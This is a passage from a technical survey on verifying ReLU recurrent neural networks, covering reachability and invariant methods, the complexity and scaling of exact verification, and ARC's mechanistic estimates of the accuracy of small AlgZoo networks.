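Together, the methods settled all 30 cases. The property holds for 27 ranges and fails for the three around the weakest positive evidence, 0.001.

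The hard ranges are difficult for different reasons. For positive evidence, the number of polyhedra grows very quickly, and invariants help because they let the verifier drop many of them. For negative evidence, the polyhedra become complicated, with about 100,000 faces within the first 15 steps. With star sets, NNV doesn't need to compute those faces, and it settled each of the three ranges in half a second. However, the invariant method must check whether one set contains another, which requires converting a star set back to faces.

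The second property tests a theory about decision-making. Some researchers think the brain adds up evidence over time, while others think a single strong burst can trigger a choice. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one opposing sample among the first four could overturn an otherwise consistent stimulus. This was harder to verify. Of 48 cases, the invariant method settled 23, averaging 804 seconds, and exact NNV settled 29, averaging 30 seconds. The paper also states that each method settled four cases that the other did not, which is impossible with those totals, so the number of cases still open is unclear.

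Zhang and colleagues also tried SPACER, a model checker in the SMT solver Z3 that searches backward from a violation toward the start and generalizes the intermediate results. It solved variants of the first property but took more than 20 hours, mainly because its exact arithmetic produces longer and longer numbers. The polyhedral methods use rounded numbers, which makes them much faster but can introduce small errors into their results. Zhang and colleagues consider these errors insignificant.

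### Agents that run indefinitely

An agent with a recurrent memory may run indefinitely. Along with their bounded method, Hosseini and Lomuscio gave an algorithm for proving that the agent's environment always stays within a set of states $C$. Both methods apply to ReLU agents with one or more recurrent layers, in environments that linear constraints can describe or closely approximate.

The algorithm finds, layer by layer, a set of memories the agent can hold while the environment is in $C$. From these it computes all the actions the agent could take. A mixed-integer solver then checks whether any of these actions could move the environment from a state in $C$ to one outside it. If none can, $C$ is an inductive invariant, and the property holds forever.

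This check is sound but can fail for a safe agent, because it pairs every state in $C$ with every possible action. Suppose the state $s$ must stay between −10 and 10, and an action $a$ changes it to $0.5s + a$. If the actions lie between −4 and 4, the next state is between −9 and 9, and the proof succeeds. If the agent can choose $a = 6$, the proof fails because the check includes a move from 10 to 11, even if the agent only chooses 6 when $s$ is negative. Hosseini and Lomuscio report no experiments, so we do not know how often the algorithm succeeds on trained agents.

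### Computing the invariant with a mixed-integer solver

The 2025 method of Teichrib and Schulze Darup finds sets that a piecewise-affine system with a feedforward controller never leaves under any allowed disturbance. Control theorists call such sets robustly positively invariant.

The procedure starts with all permitted states. It computes a polyhedron that contains every state the system can reach from them in one step, and removes anything outside the permitted set. It repeats this until the next polyhedron lies inside the current one, which is then invariant. The user chooses the directions of the polyhedra's faces in advance, and a mixed-integer program finds how far the next states extend in each direction.

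For the neuron that halves its memory, the permitted values range from 0 to 3. One step maps them to values from 0 to 2.5, all of which are permitted, so the full interval from 0 to 3 is already invariant. Further steps lower the upper limit to 2.25, 2.125 and so on, approaching 2. The procedure also uses these shrinking intervals to find a small set that every run eventually enters, and it stops when the set is within a chosen factor of its limit.

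Each program covers only one step, so the total work grows linearly with the number of steps. A single program for all the steps would be more precise, but its solving time could grow exponentially.

Both case studies have two state variables. The first system has four affine regions, and each coordinate of the disturbance can be up to 0.15. The procedure found a large invariant set after one repetition and a small one after 51. The second system is nonlinear, and Teichrib and Schulze Darup approximate it with nine affine regions and an error of at most 0.1186. They treat the error as a disturbance, so the result also holds for the original system. The large set took 19 repetitions and the small one 20.

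For a recurrent network, the inputs would take the place of the disturbances. Bounding a memory of 16 neurons with a box would require solving 32 programs per repetition, each with at most 16 binary variables, which is small for a modern solver. The main risk is that no suitable box is invariant. If so, the user has to add slanted faces, and it may not be obvious which ones.

### Networks that run without input

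If a network receives no input, or the same input at every step, its starting memory determines everything that follows. The response phase of the random-dot network is an example. The memory may settle at a fixed point, cycle through several values, grow without limit, or behave chaotically.

The mask-by-mask search for fixed points described earlier also works for cycles. To find a cycle of $k$ memories, one chooses $k$ masks, multiplies out the $k$ affine maps, solves for a memory that returns to itself, and checks that each memory lies in the region of its mask. Consider the neuron

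$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2h_t).$$

If the neuron is always on, the equation $h = 1 - 2h$ gives the fixed point $1/3$. If it is on at one step and off at the next, it cycles between 0 and 1. Both solutions are consistent with their masks. The fixed point is unstable because, near it, each step doubles the distance from it. The cycle is stable because the neuron is off at one of its two steps, which erases any small disturbance. Every nonnegative starting value except $1/3$ ends up in the cycle, so we know the long-term behavior of every run of this neuron.

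For larger networks, there are about $2^{dk}$ combinations of masks, or about 280 trillion when $d = 16$ and $k = 3$. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) avoid trying them all with an algorithm called SCYFI. It starts from random masks and solves the equations. If the solution lies in regions with different masks, SCYFI tries those masks next. In the example, a first guess of "off" gives $h = 0$, where the neuron is on, so SCYFI tries "on" next and finds the fixed point.

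In tests with $d = 2$, the number of guesses SCYFI needed to find a cycle grew only linearly with its length. In larger networks with one known fixed point, the growth with $d$ depended on the weights but was polynomial or slower in realistic cases. Each solution it finds is exact, but the search is random, so failing to find another cycle does not prove that none exists.

Small changes in the weights can create or destroy fixed points and cycles. Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network to imitate the voltage of a rodent neuron. Partway through training, the network was imitating the neuron quite well, but shortly afterward such a change made its state diverge toward minus infinity. A proof about a network's long-run behavior therefore applies only to the exact weights the verifier analyzed.

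When a network has several stable fixed points or cycles, the next question is which starting memories lead to which. The regions often meet along the stable manifold of a saddle, a fixed point or cycle that attracts the state in some directions and repels it in others. The stable manifold consists of all the states that end up at the saddle itself. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* describes how to trace it from one linear region to the next:

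1. In the region that contains the saddle, the manifold is flat, and the eigenvectors of the affine map give its directions.
2. The algorithm samples points on this piece and runs the network backward until they enter neighboring regions.
3. In each new region, it fits a flat or curved piece to the points that arrive there.
4. It repeats the process from the new pieces.

The largest example with such a boundary is a network with 25 state variables, trained on recordings from a brain cell. Its boundary separates a resting state from a 38-step cycle that corresponds to regular firing. The resting state is about 1.2 from the boundary and the closest point of the cycle is about 2.3 away, so a smaller push can move the network out of the resting state than out of the cycle.

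An exact boundary would certify the long-run behavior of every starting state on either side of it. The traced boundary is weaker evidence because it depends on sampled points and fitted pieces, and the algorithm may miss a region. In a chaotic system, the manifold can also fold into a fractal that no finite number of pieces can describe.

Running the network backward also requires that no two states lead to the same next state. A standard ReLU network fails this condition in any mode where a neuron is off. The networks in these experiments can meet it because they carry part of each neuron's old value around the ReLU, and an extra term in training encourages them to do so.

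## How does the cost grow with hidden size and sequence length?

For a fixed number of steps $T$, an exact method always finishes in principle, but it may take too long to be practical. The usual measure of difficulty is the number of conceivable activation patterns, $2^{dT}$ for hidden size $d$, though many of these may never occur. A verifier checking a small set of inputs has even fewer patterns to consider, because only the ReLUs that are unstable on that set matter.

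### Conceivable patterns, realised patterns and unstable ReLUs

The two-neuron network that finds the smaller of two numbers has 16 conceivable patterns, and 4 of them have a region of their own. These counts don't depend on what the verifier is asked to prove, but the number of unstable ReLUs does. Suppose the input is (3, 1) and each number can change by up to $\varepsilon$. The pre-activations at the first step are $x_0$ and $-x_0$, which keep their signs until $\varepsilon$ exceeds 3. At the second step they are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$. These start 2 away from zero and can move by up to $2\varepsilon$, so their signs can change once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1.

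| Permitted change | Unstable ReLUs | On-off combinations left | Regions the inputs reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| between 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| above 3 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

A stable ReLU needs no split, binary variable or relaxation. With $k$ unstable ReLUs, there are at most $2^k$ combinations of active and inactive states to consider, however large $d$ and $T$ are, and usually fewer because the neurons' signs depend on one another.

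For small changes, a similar calculation works in any network. Near a given input sequence the network is affine, so each pre-activation is its original value $z$ plus a weighted sum of the changes to the inputs. Let $s$ be the sum of the absolute values of those weights. The pre-activation then ranges from $z - \varepsilon s$ to $z + \varepsilon s$, and the ReLU is unstable when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{|z|}{s}.$$

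As the input set grows, more ReLUs become unstable, starting with those whose pre-activations are closest to zero relative to their sensitivity $s$. After the first few, the formula is only approximate, because the network is no longer affine on the whole set.

Sequence length matters because $s$ includes the effect of every earlier input. For a neuron that halves its memory at each step, $s = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots$, which stays below 2. For a neuron that adds each input to its full memory, $s = t$, so the same disturbance has ten times as much effect at step 50 as at step 5. Even if the number of unstable ReLUs per step levels off, their total $k$ grows with $T$, so $2^k$ grows exponentially.

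In the exact analysis by Tran and colleagues, the number of stars varied widely with the input, even though the small speaker-recognition network and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ stayed the same. At 20 steps, 10 of the 25 test sequences produced a single star, the median was 12, and the maximum was 4,181. Tran and colleagues also varied $\varepsilon$ on a network with 8 memory neurons. The approximate method took longer as $\varepsilon$ grew, except in its fastest setting, which builds the set without solving linear programs.

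Small input sets lose their advantage when a property concerns every possible input. Drammis and colleagues enumerated the regions of feedforward image classifiers with two layers of 11, 13 or 15 neurons, over all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adding two neurons to each layer multiplied the number of regions by about ten, while the number of conceivable activation patterns grew by a factor of 16. The largest enumerations exceeded 100 million regions. Two layers of 15 neurons have about 1.07 billion conceivable patterns, so a large share of them can occur.

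### A bound on the patterns that can occur

Geometry limits how many activation patterns a network can realise. If a network has no biases and receives one number per step, fixing its activation pattern for the first $t-1$ steps makes each pre-activation at step $t$ a linear function of the $t$ inputs so far, with no constant term. The pre-activation is therefore zero on a hyperplane through the origin, a flat surface with one dimension less than the input space.

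To count the pieces that $d$ such hyperplanes create, pick one of them and place a parallel copy on each side of it. Every piece lies on one side of the chosen hyperplane and, because pieces extend outward from the origin without end, it crosses the copy on that side. The other $d-1$ hyperplanes cut each copy, which has $t-1$ dimensions, into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\binom{d-1}{i}$ parts. There are two copies, and the same argument applies at every step, so the number of patterns is at most

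$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \; 2\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\binom{d-1}{i}.$$

For $d = 4$ and $T = 3$, the factors are 2, 8 and 14.

| $d$ | $T$ | Conceivable patterns, $2^{dT}$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 4,096 | 224 |
| 16 | 10 | $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{33}$ |

The bound is loose because it is computed as if every hyperplane cut the whole space, when each earlier pattern covers only part of it. With $d = 2$ and $T = 2$, for instance, the first step leaves two half-planes, and two lines through the origin cut each half-plane into at most three pieces, so the true maximum is 6. Accounting for the half-spaces at every step lowers the other two bounds to 110 and about $4 \times 10^{31}$. Biases raise the limit because the hyperplanes no longer have to pass through the origin. For $d = 16$ and $T = 10$, the bound with biases is about $10^{36}$.

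In long sequences, geometry stops limiting the number of modes at later steps. The factor for step $t$ reaches $2^d$ at $t = d$, so for $d = 16$ the bound allows all 65,536 modes at every step from the 16th on. This happens sooner with more inputs per step. The speaker-recognition networks receive 40 numbers at a time and have at most 8 neurons in a memory layer, so the bound allows every combination of active and inactive neurons in a layer from the first step.

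If a network keeps few neurons on, fewer activation patterns can follow at the next step. Huchette and colleagues call this a bottleneck effect. If only 4 of 16 neurons are on, the hidden state can vary in at most four directions. With one new input, the next pre-activations depend on only five numbers, so at most 6,885 patterns can follow instead of 65,536. Drammis and colleagues saw this effect in their classifiers, where first-layer regions with more active neurons contained more second-layer regions and took longer to process.

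A single unknown number can still produce exponentially many patterns. In an example from Huchette and colleagues, four ReLUs compute a zigzag that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, then does so again, as the input goes from 0 to 1. Passing the output through the same layer again splits each of the four segments into four, so $T$ layers give $4^T$ segments. Every layer after the first has the same weights, so this is a recurrent network with $d = 4$ that receives one input at the start. After ten steps it has 1,048,576 segments.

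The zigzag's weights are chosen by hand, but Vincent and Schwager's trained pendulum model, with 12 neurons and two unknown starting values, had only 2,781 regions after 50 steps. So hidden size and sequence length alone do not determine how many patterns a network will use.

### Why no known method is always fast

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Reachability within $T$ steps is in NP because a proposed activation pattern reduces it to one linear program. This problem is also NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

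This is already true for a single step. To see why, take the problem known as 3-SAT: given a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Give the network one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let it compute the sum of the following terms:

- For each variable, $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$. This is zero if $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between.
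- For each clause, a ReLU that is positive if the clause is false. For "A or not B or C" it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_B - x_A - x_C)$.

The output is never negative, and it reaches zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach zero would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, the network needs 300 neurons and one step.

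A violation always has a short proof, namely the input or pattern that causes it, but safety may not. Most complexity theorists doubt that every problem in NP has short proofs for its "no" answers. If they are right, some safe networks have no short certificate in any format, and better search methods would not help because the certificate itself would be too long to write down.

Fixing $T$ alone doesn't make the problem tractable, as the one-step example shows. Keeping the network narrow does not help either if the run can be long: Bournez and colleagues' NP-completeness result applies to blocks only four neurons wide. But the problem does become tractable if one of the following is fixed:

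- **Both $d$ and $T$.** There are at most $2^{dT}$ linear programs to solve, and that number no longer grows, even if the network has more inputs or longer weights.
- **The number of unstable ReLUs.** At most $2^k$ linear programs are enough, even if $d$ and $T$ grow. The count must come from bounds that the verifier can compute quickly.
- **$T$ and the number of inputs.** The number of regions is then at most polynomial in $d$. But for one input per step and no biases, the bound above grows like $d^{T(T-1)/2}$, which for ten steps is $d^{45}$.

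Of these, only a limit on unstable ReLUs is likely to help with a large network in practice.

### What "without unrolling" saves

Tran and colleagues, like Zhang and Xu, say their methods avoid unrolling the network. This is true in that neither method builds a feedforward network with $T$ copies of the memory layer, but the sets they compute still grow with every step.

The approximate star has the same variables and inequalities as the triangle relaxation of the unrolled network. If both methods use the same neuron bounds, they solve equivalent linear programs.

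A hybrid zonotope also grows with every unstable ReLU. Zhang and Xu's limit $N_b$ caps the binary generators, but the relaxed ReLUs turn theirs into continuous ones:

| Two-cart example at step 5 | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, $N_b = 9$ | 40 | 9 | 27 |
| Relaxed, $N_b = 2$ | 47 | 2 | 27 |

With a fixed $N_b$, the number of on-off combinations stops growing, but the linear programs for each combination still get larger as $T$ increases.

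Reachability methods save work by using the set computed at each step as the starting point for the next, so one pass checks every sequence length up to $T$. RNSVerify instead builds a separate unrolling for each of the agent's actions. Stable ReLUs also add nothing to the description of the reachable set, although a mixed-integer encoding of the unrolled network can remove them too, as Hosseini and colleagues do.

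RnnVerify depends less on the sequence length $T$, although its search for bounds still depends on a maximum length. With an inductive invariant, verification no longer depends on $T$, but the single step the verifier checks can still involve up to $2^d$ modes.

### How running times grow in practice

With the better exact methods, the number of stars or the running time grows by much less than a factor of $2^d$ per step. In the hardest cases of Tran and colleagues, the number of stars grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 per step, and the running time of Hosseini and colleagues' recursive encoding grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. This growth is still exponential, so at 1.6 per step, a thousand times more computing power extends the sequence by only about 15 steps. Drammis and colleagues gained a factor of about 100 by using 99 parallel workers, which would add about ten steps at the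 same rate.

The running time of linear bound propagation has no exponential term. To find the bounds at one step, the method works back through all the earlier steps, multiplying $d \times d$ matrices. The total work is on the order of $d^3T^2$, or about 4 billion multiplications for $d = 128$ and $T = 45$, which takes a modern computer seconds or less. With longer sequences, running time is less of a problem than the accumulation of errors, which reduces how much the method can certify.

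Tran and colleagues' approximate method is slower because it solves linear programs that grow with $T$. These are its average times per input in seconds:

| Memory neurons | $T = 5$ | $T = 10$ | $T = 20$ | $T = 20$, fastest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 + 2 (two layers) | 0.04 | 0.52 | 92 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 4 + 4 (two layers) | 0.07 | 4.2 | 509 | 0.43 |

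The number of memory neurons is a poor guide to running time. At 20 steps, the running times of two networks with four memory neurons each differ by a factor of about 700. The two-layer networks probably have more unstable ReLUs, each of which makes all the later linear programs larger. With only one trained network of each kind, we cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the layers rather than the particular weights.

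The evidence on how exact methods scale with $d$ is weaker, because published exact runs on recurrent networks vary $T$ much more than $d$. Drammis and colleagues measured the tenfold growth on feedforward networks over the full input space. Growth could be slower for a robustness query on a recurrent network if most of the added neurons are stable.

### The largest reported cases

The following table gives the largest case from each method's own experiments on ReLU recurrent networks. A sum such as 4 + 8 means two memory layers.

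| Method | $d$ | $T$ | Property | What can vary | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNSVerify (Akintunde and colleagues) | 16 | 8 | Pendulum's angle stays within a limit | Starting angle, within $\pi/64$, and starting speed | Yes |
| Recursive encoding with bounds (Hosseini and colleagues) | 32 + 32 | 10 | Lander's angle stays within a limit | Starting state | Yes |
| Exact stars (Tran and colleagues) | Not stated | 20 | Robustness | 40 numbers per step, each by 0.01 | Yes |
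| Approximate stars (Tran and colleagues) | 8 or 4 + 4 | 20 | Robustness | 40 numbers per step, each by 0.01 | No |
| RnnVerify (Jacoby and colleagues) | 8 or 4 + 4 | 20 | Runner-up cannot overtake the winner | 40 numbers per step, each by 0.01 | No |
| Hybrid zonotopes (Zhang and Xu) | 4 + 8 | 5 | Forward and backward reachable sets | Four starting values, in ranges 0.25 or 0.5 wide | Yes |
| Region walking (Vincent and Schwager) | 12 | 50 | Reachable set of a pendulum model | Starting angle and speed, up to 90 in either direction | Yes |
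| Polyhedra with invariants (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues) | 7 | 110 | Correct choice of direction | One number at each of 50 steps | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Linear bounds with splitting (Lin and Hong) | 128 | 45 | Robustness | Every step, within a ball of radius 0.005 or more | No |

Ranking the methods by $d$ or $T$ would be a mistake because their test problems also differ in the number of unknown inputs and the shape of the input set. The pendulum model involves 600 ReLU decisions but only two unknown numbers, while the speaker-recognition queries have 800 unknown numbers. Lin and Hong limit the overall size of the change at each step, which gives a ball, while Tran and colleagues limit each number separately, which gives a box. With 40 numbers per step, the corners of a box with half-width $\varepsilon$ are 6.3 times as far from the centre as the surface of a ball with radius $\varepsilon$.

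The rows also represent different degrees of success, since an approximate method can finish without giving a definite answer. Some test cases, such as the network that Zhang, Shinn and colleagues trained with verification in mind, may be easier than others.

The methods may be able to handle larger values of $T$ than these. For instance, Tran and colleagues stopped at 20 steps, where the exact method took only 25 seconds on average.

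The number of unstable ReLUs would be a fairer basis for comparison. Zhang and Xu report it for every step. The star counts of Tran and colleagues give similar information, since a run with no unstable ReLUs produces a single star. Reporting this number alongside $d$, $T$ and the running time would show whether a method had solved a hard problem or a large network had happened to be almost affine on the chosen inputs.

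## What can be proved about how often a trained network is right?

Few trained networks are right on every input. A complete verifier returns a counterexample whether a network fails on one input in a million or one in three. An auditor therefore also needs the failure rate, which depends on how likely each input is.

The recurrent networks in AlgZoo, which ARC published in January 2026, are good test cases for this question. The ones ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each has one ReLU layer, no biases and one input number per step, so it has $d + d^2 + dT$ parameters. ARC measures accuracy on inputs drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

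| $d$ | $T$ | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | wrong about once in 13,000 | full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

### An error rate from six regions

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the 10-parameter network does the same job as the hand-built network with two neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output by a positive constant and compensating in the next weights changes nothing, so we can rescale the trained network until its input weights are +1 and −1. According to ARC, its recurrent weights then have the form

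$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -w_1 & w_2 \\ w_3 & -w_4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 < w_1, w_4 \le 1 \le w_2, w_3.$$

In the hand-built network all four numbers are 1.

Suppose $x_0$ is positive. The memory after the first step is $(x_0, 0)$, and the pre-activations at the second step are $x_1 - w_1 x_0$ and $w_3 x_0 - x_1$. This gives three regions:

| Inputs | Neurons on at step 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 < w_1 x_0$ | second | $x_1$ is smaller (right) |
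| $w_1 x_0 < x_1 < w_3 x_0$ | both | depends on the weights |
| $x_1 > w_3 x_0$ | first | $x_0$ is smaller (right) |

Negative values of $x_0$ give three more regions of the same kind. The hand-built network has only four regions because its two "both on" regions shrink to the line $x_1 = x_0$.

Errors can occur only where both neurons are on. There, the difference between the two scores is a multiple of $x_1 - k x_0$, where the weights determine $k$. A perfect network would have $k = 1$. In the trained network, $k$ is within about $2^{-11}$ (1/2,048) of 1 in both regions. The answer is wrong exactly when $(x_0, x_1)$ lies between the lines $x_1 = x_0$ and $x_1 = k x_0$.

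With normally distributed inputs, every direction in the plane is equally likely, so the error rate is an angle divided by a full turn. Changing the slope of a line from 1 to $1 + \eta$ turns it by about $\eta/2$ radians. Each of the two regions contributes one such wedge, for a total angle of $\eta$, and the error rate is

$$\frac{\eta}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{2\pi \cdot 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

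This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few arithmetic operations. Estimating the same rate to within about 10% by testing would require around 100 errors, which takes about 1.3 million random inputs.

### Integrating over every region

The same approach works in principle for any network in this family:

1. List the linear regions with an exact method, such as star sets or region walking.
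2. Cut each region according to which input is the largest and which is the second-largest. There are $T(T-1)$ cases.
3. In each piece, keep only the inputs for which the right answer has the highest score. This adds at most $T - 1$ linear inequalities.
4. Calculate the probability that a random input falls in each remaining polyhedron, and add up the results.

Computing the exact accuracy requires integrating the input distribution over every polyhedron and summing the results, whereas a verifier that checks a yes-or-no property only has to determine whether a polyhedron is empty.

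For the 32-parameter network this is still easy. Without biases, every piece is a cone with its tip at the origin, and its probability is the share of a sphere that it covers. A cone in three dimensions cuts the sphere in a polygon whose sides are arcs of great circles. On a sphere of radius 1, the area of a polygon with $n$ corners is the sum of its angles minus $(n-2)\pi$. There are at most 110 regions and six cases for each, so there are at most 660 polygons.

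For the 432-parameter network, the bound on the number of regions is about $4 \times 10^{31}$, and each region has 90 cases. The integrals are also harder, because there is generally no simple formula for the probability of a cone in ten dimensions. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on random intersections of half-spaces. A trained network's regions are also intersections of half-spaces, but their faces all come from the same weights and are not random.

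An incomplete list of regions still gives a valid guarantee. If the regions examined cover 90% of the probability, and the network is right on 88 of those 90 percentage points, its accuracy must be between 88% and 98%. To prove that the 432-parameter network is at least 90% accurate, a verifier would need regions that cover at least 90% of the probability. No one appears to have published how many regions that would take.

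### Competing with random sampling

Testing is very cheap for networks this small. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. If the true accuracy is $p$, the average squared error of an estimate from $n$ random inputs is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

For $p = 0.953$ and 10,000 inputs, the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points. The calculation takes 29 million multiplications, which a computer does in a fraction of a second.

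ARC uses this as its practical standard. It calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is derived from the network's weights instead of generalized from individual runs, and it compares the squared errors of the two approaches for the same amount of computation. A mechanistic estimate can be very crude, such as an estimate made before any analysis that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. An estimate could also be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. A better test would use networks trained from different random starting points, but it would take more computation.

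ARC conjectures that some mechanistic procedure can always do at least as well as sampling, if given suitable advice about the network. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. For most of the larger AlgZoo networks, including the one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling.

Such a method would be most useful for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that requires three independent conditions. If each holds about once in a million inputs, all three hold about once in $10^{18}$, far too rarely for testing to find. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three rates separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them.

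A mechanistic estimate need not be a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* objects to proofs mainly because they must allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts of a network, including interactions that have little to do with its behavior. Suppose a calculation has ten error terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. A proof that uses only these bounds must allow for a total error of 0.1. If the terms are independent, the total will usually be within about 0.03 of zero, but proving that they are independent may be harder than the original problem.

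In a project supported by ARC, researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every input gave the tightest bound and the longest proof. Proofs that relied more on the network's structure were shorter, but their bounds were looser.

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which assumes that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has found a relation. People use the same reasoning when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of $\pi$ are zeros, which nobody has proved. For the same transformer, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But a relation nobody has noticed can make the estimate wrong in either direction, so it is not a certificate of the kind a sound verifier produces.

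### Surprise accounting

ARC's second yardstick, surprise accounting, assesses whether an explanation accounts for a network's performance. It adds the number of coincidences in the explanation, meaning checks that happened to work out, to how surprising the performance remains once we accept the explanation. Both are measured in bits.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 inputs contributes one bit of surprise, 256 bits in total. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noting this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and reduces the remaining surprise to $256 \log_2(4/3) \approx 106$ bits. The lower half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the upper half. Checking this takes 22 more bits, one for each matching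 pair of gates or connections. The output is then certain, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts about 40 bits:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights, and whether each recurrent weight is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of the two inputs has the larger coefficient in the four regions without errors | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, to one part in $2^{11}$ | 22 |

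The count is somewhat arbitrary. For example, the four comparisons in the second row follow from the checks in the first, so one could argue for 36 bits.

ARC counts an explanation as complete if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network. Nobody has measured that number here, but ARC considers 40 bits plausible because training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal.

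By this standard, a list of regions can prove the exact accuracy of a larger network without explaining it. The number of bits in the weights limits how much training can have selected. If each of the 432 weights takes 32 bits, the limit is 13,824 bits. An explanation that needs one fortunate check per region would exceed that limit with more than 13,824 regions.

ARC considers a pure region-by-region account inadequate for the 32-parameter network, so its analysis relies on approximate symmetries. The task has a symmetry at this length because the second-largest of three numbers is also the second-smallest, so reversing the sign of all three doesn't change its position. If a network's behavior on an input mirrors its behavior on the negated input, an analysis of half the regions covers the rest. A trained network's symmetries hold only approximately, which adds some error to the estimate.

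ARC credits the detailed notes on this network to George Robinson and Jacob Hilton. Hilton gives two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and amounts of computation. ARC reports that the estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling, but is less certain that they amount to a full understanding. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

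### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for features instead, meaning quantities with a clear interpretation that the memory represents. After rescaling, five of the 16 neurons approximately follow simple rules. Write $n_i$ for the old value of neuron $i$, in ARC's numbering, and $x$ for the latest input:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{neuron 2:}\quad & \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4) \\
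\text{neuron 4:}\quad & \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4) \\
\text{neuron 7:}\quad & \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x) \\
\text{neuron 6:}\quad & \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - x) \\
\text{neuron 1:}\quad & \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 + n_6 - n_7 - x)
\end{aligned}$$

With the inputs 1, 3, 2 and 0, these rules give:

| Step | Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
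| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds it. Induction proves this for input sequences of any length, as long as the rules hold exactly.

Neuron 7 measures how far the latest input is below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number from one step back, and neuron 1 leaves out the number from two steps back. At the fourth step, the number from two steps back is 3, the largest, so neuron 1 outputs 2, the second-largest number in the sequence. In general, leaving out one input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

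ARC built a network by hand that uses 22 hidden neurons to compute all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot be a copy of this design. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to counterparts in the hand-built network.

The five rules are also approximate. If neuron 2 kept 98% of its value at each step instead of all of it, a maximum from the first step would have shrunk by about 17% by the tenth. ARC hasn't worked out how such errors affect the answer, and they matter more for neurons that depend on several others. A description of what the network does when it works reveals little about how often it fails, and one would need to know the unexplained errors to arrive at 95.3% instead of 99% or 90%.

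ARC thinks a successful estimate would have to combine these features with the kind of region-by-region analysis it used for the two smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of the estimation. It has posed an open challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does.

### Attempts since the release

The published responses to the challenge appear partial. In comments on ARC's post, Martin Keane reports that the network becomes 100% accurate if all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. So the errors must come from interference by the other eight inputs.

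For each pair of positions in these simplified inputs, Keane then works out which ReLUs are on at each step and multiplies the corresponding matrices to get a single linear map for the steps after the second of the two numbers arrives. The memory follows a spiral over time, and the readout converts the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller correction distinguishes inputs where the largest number comes first from those where it comes second.

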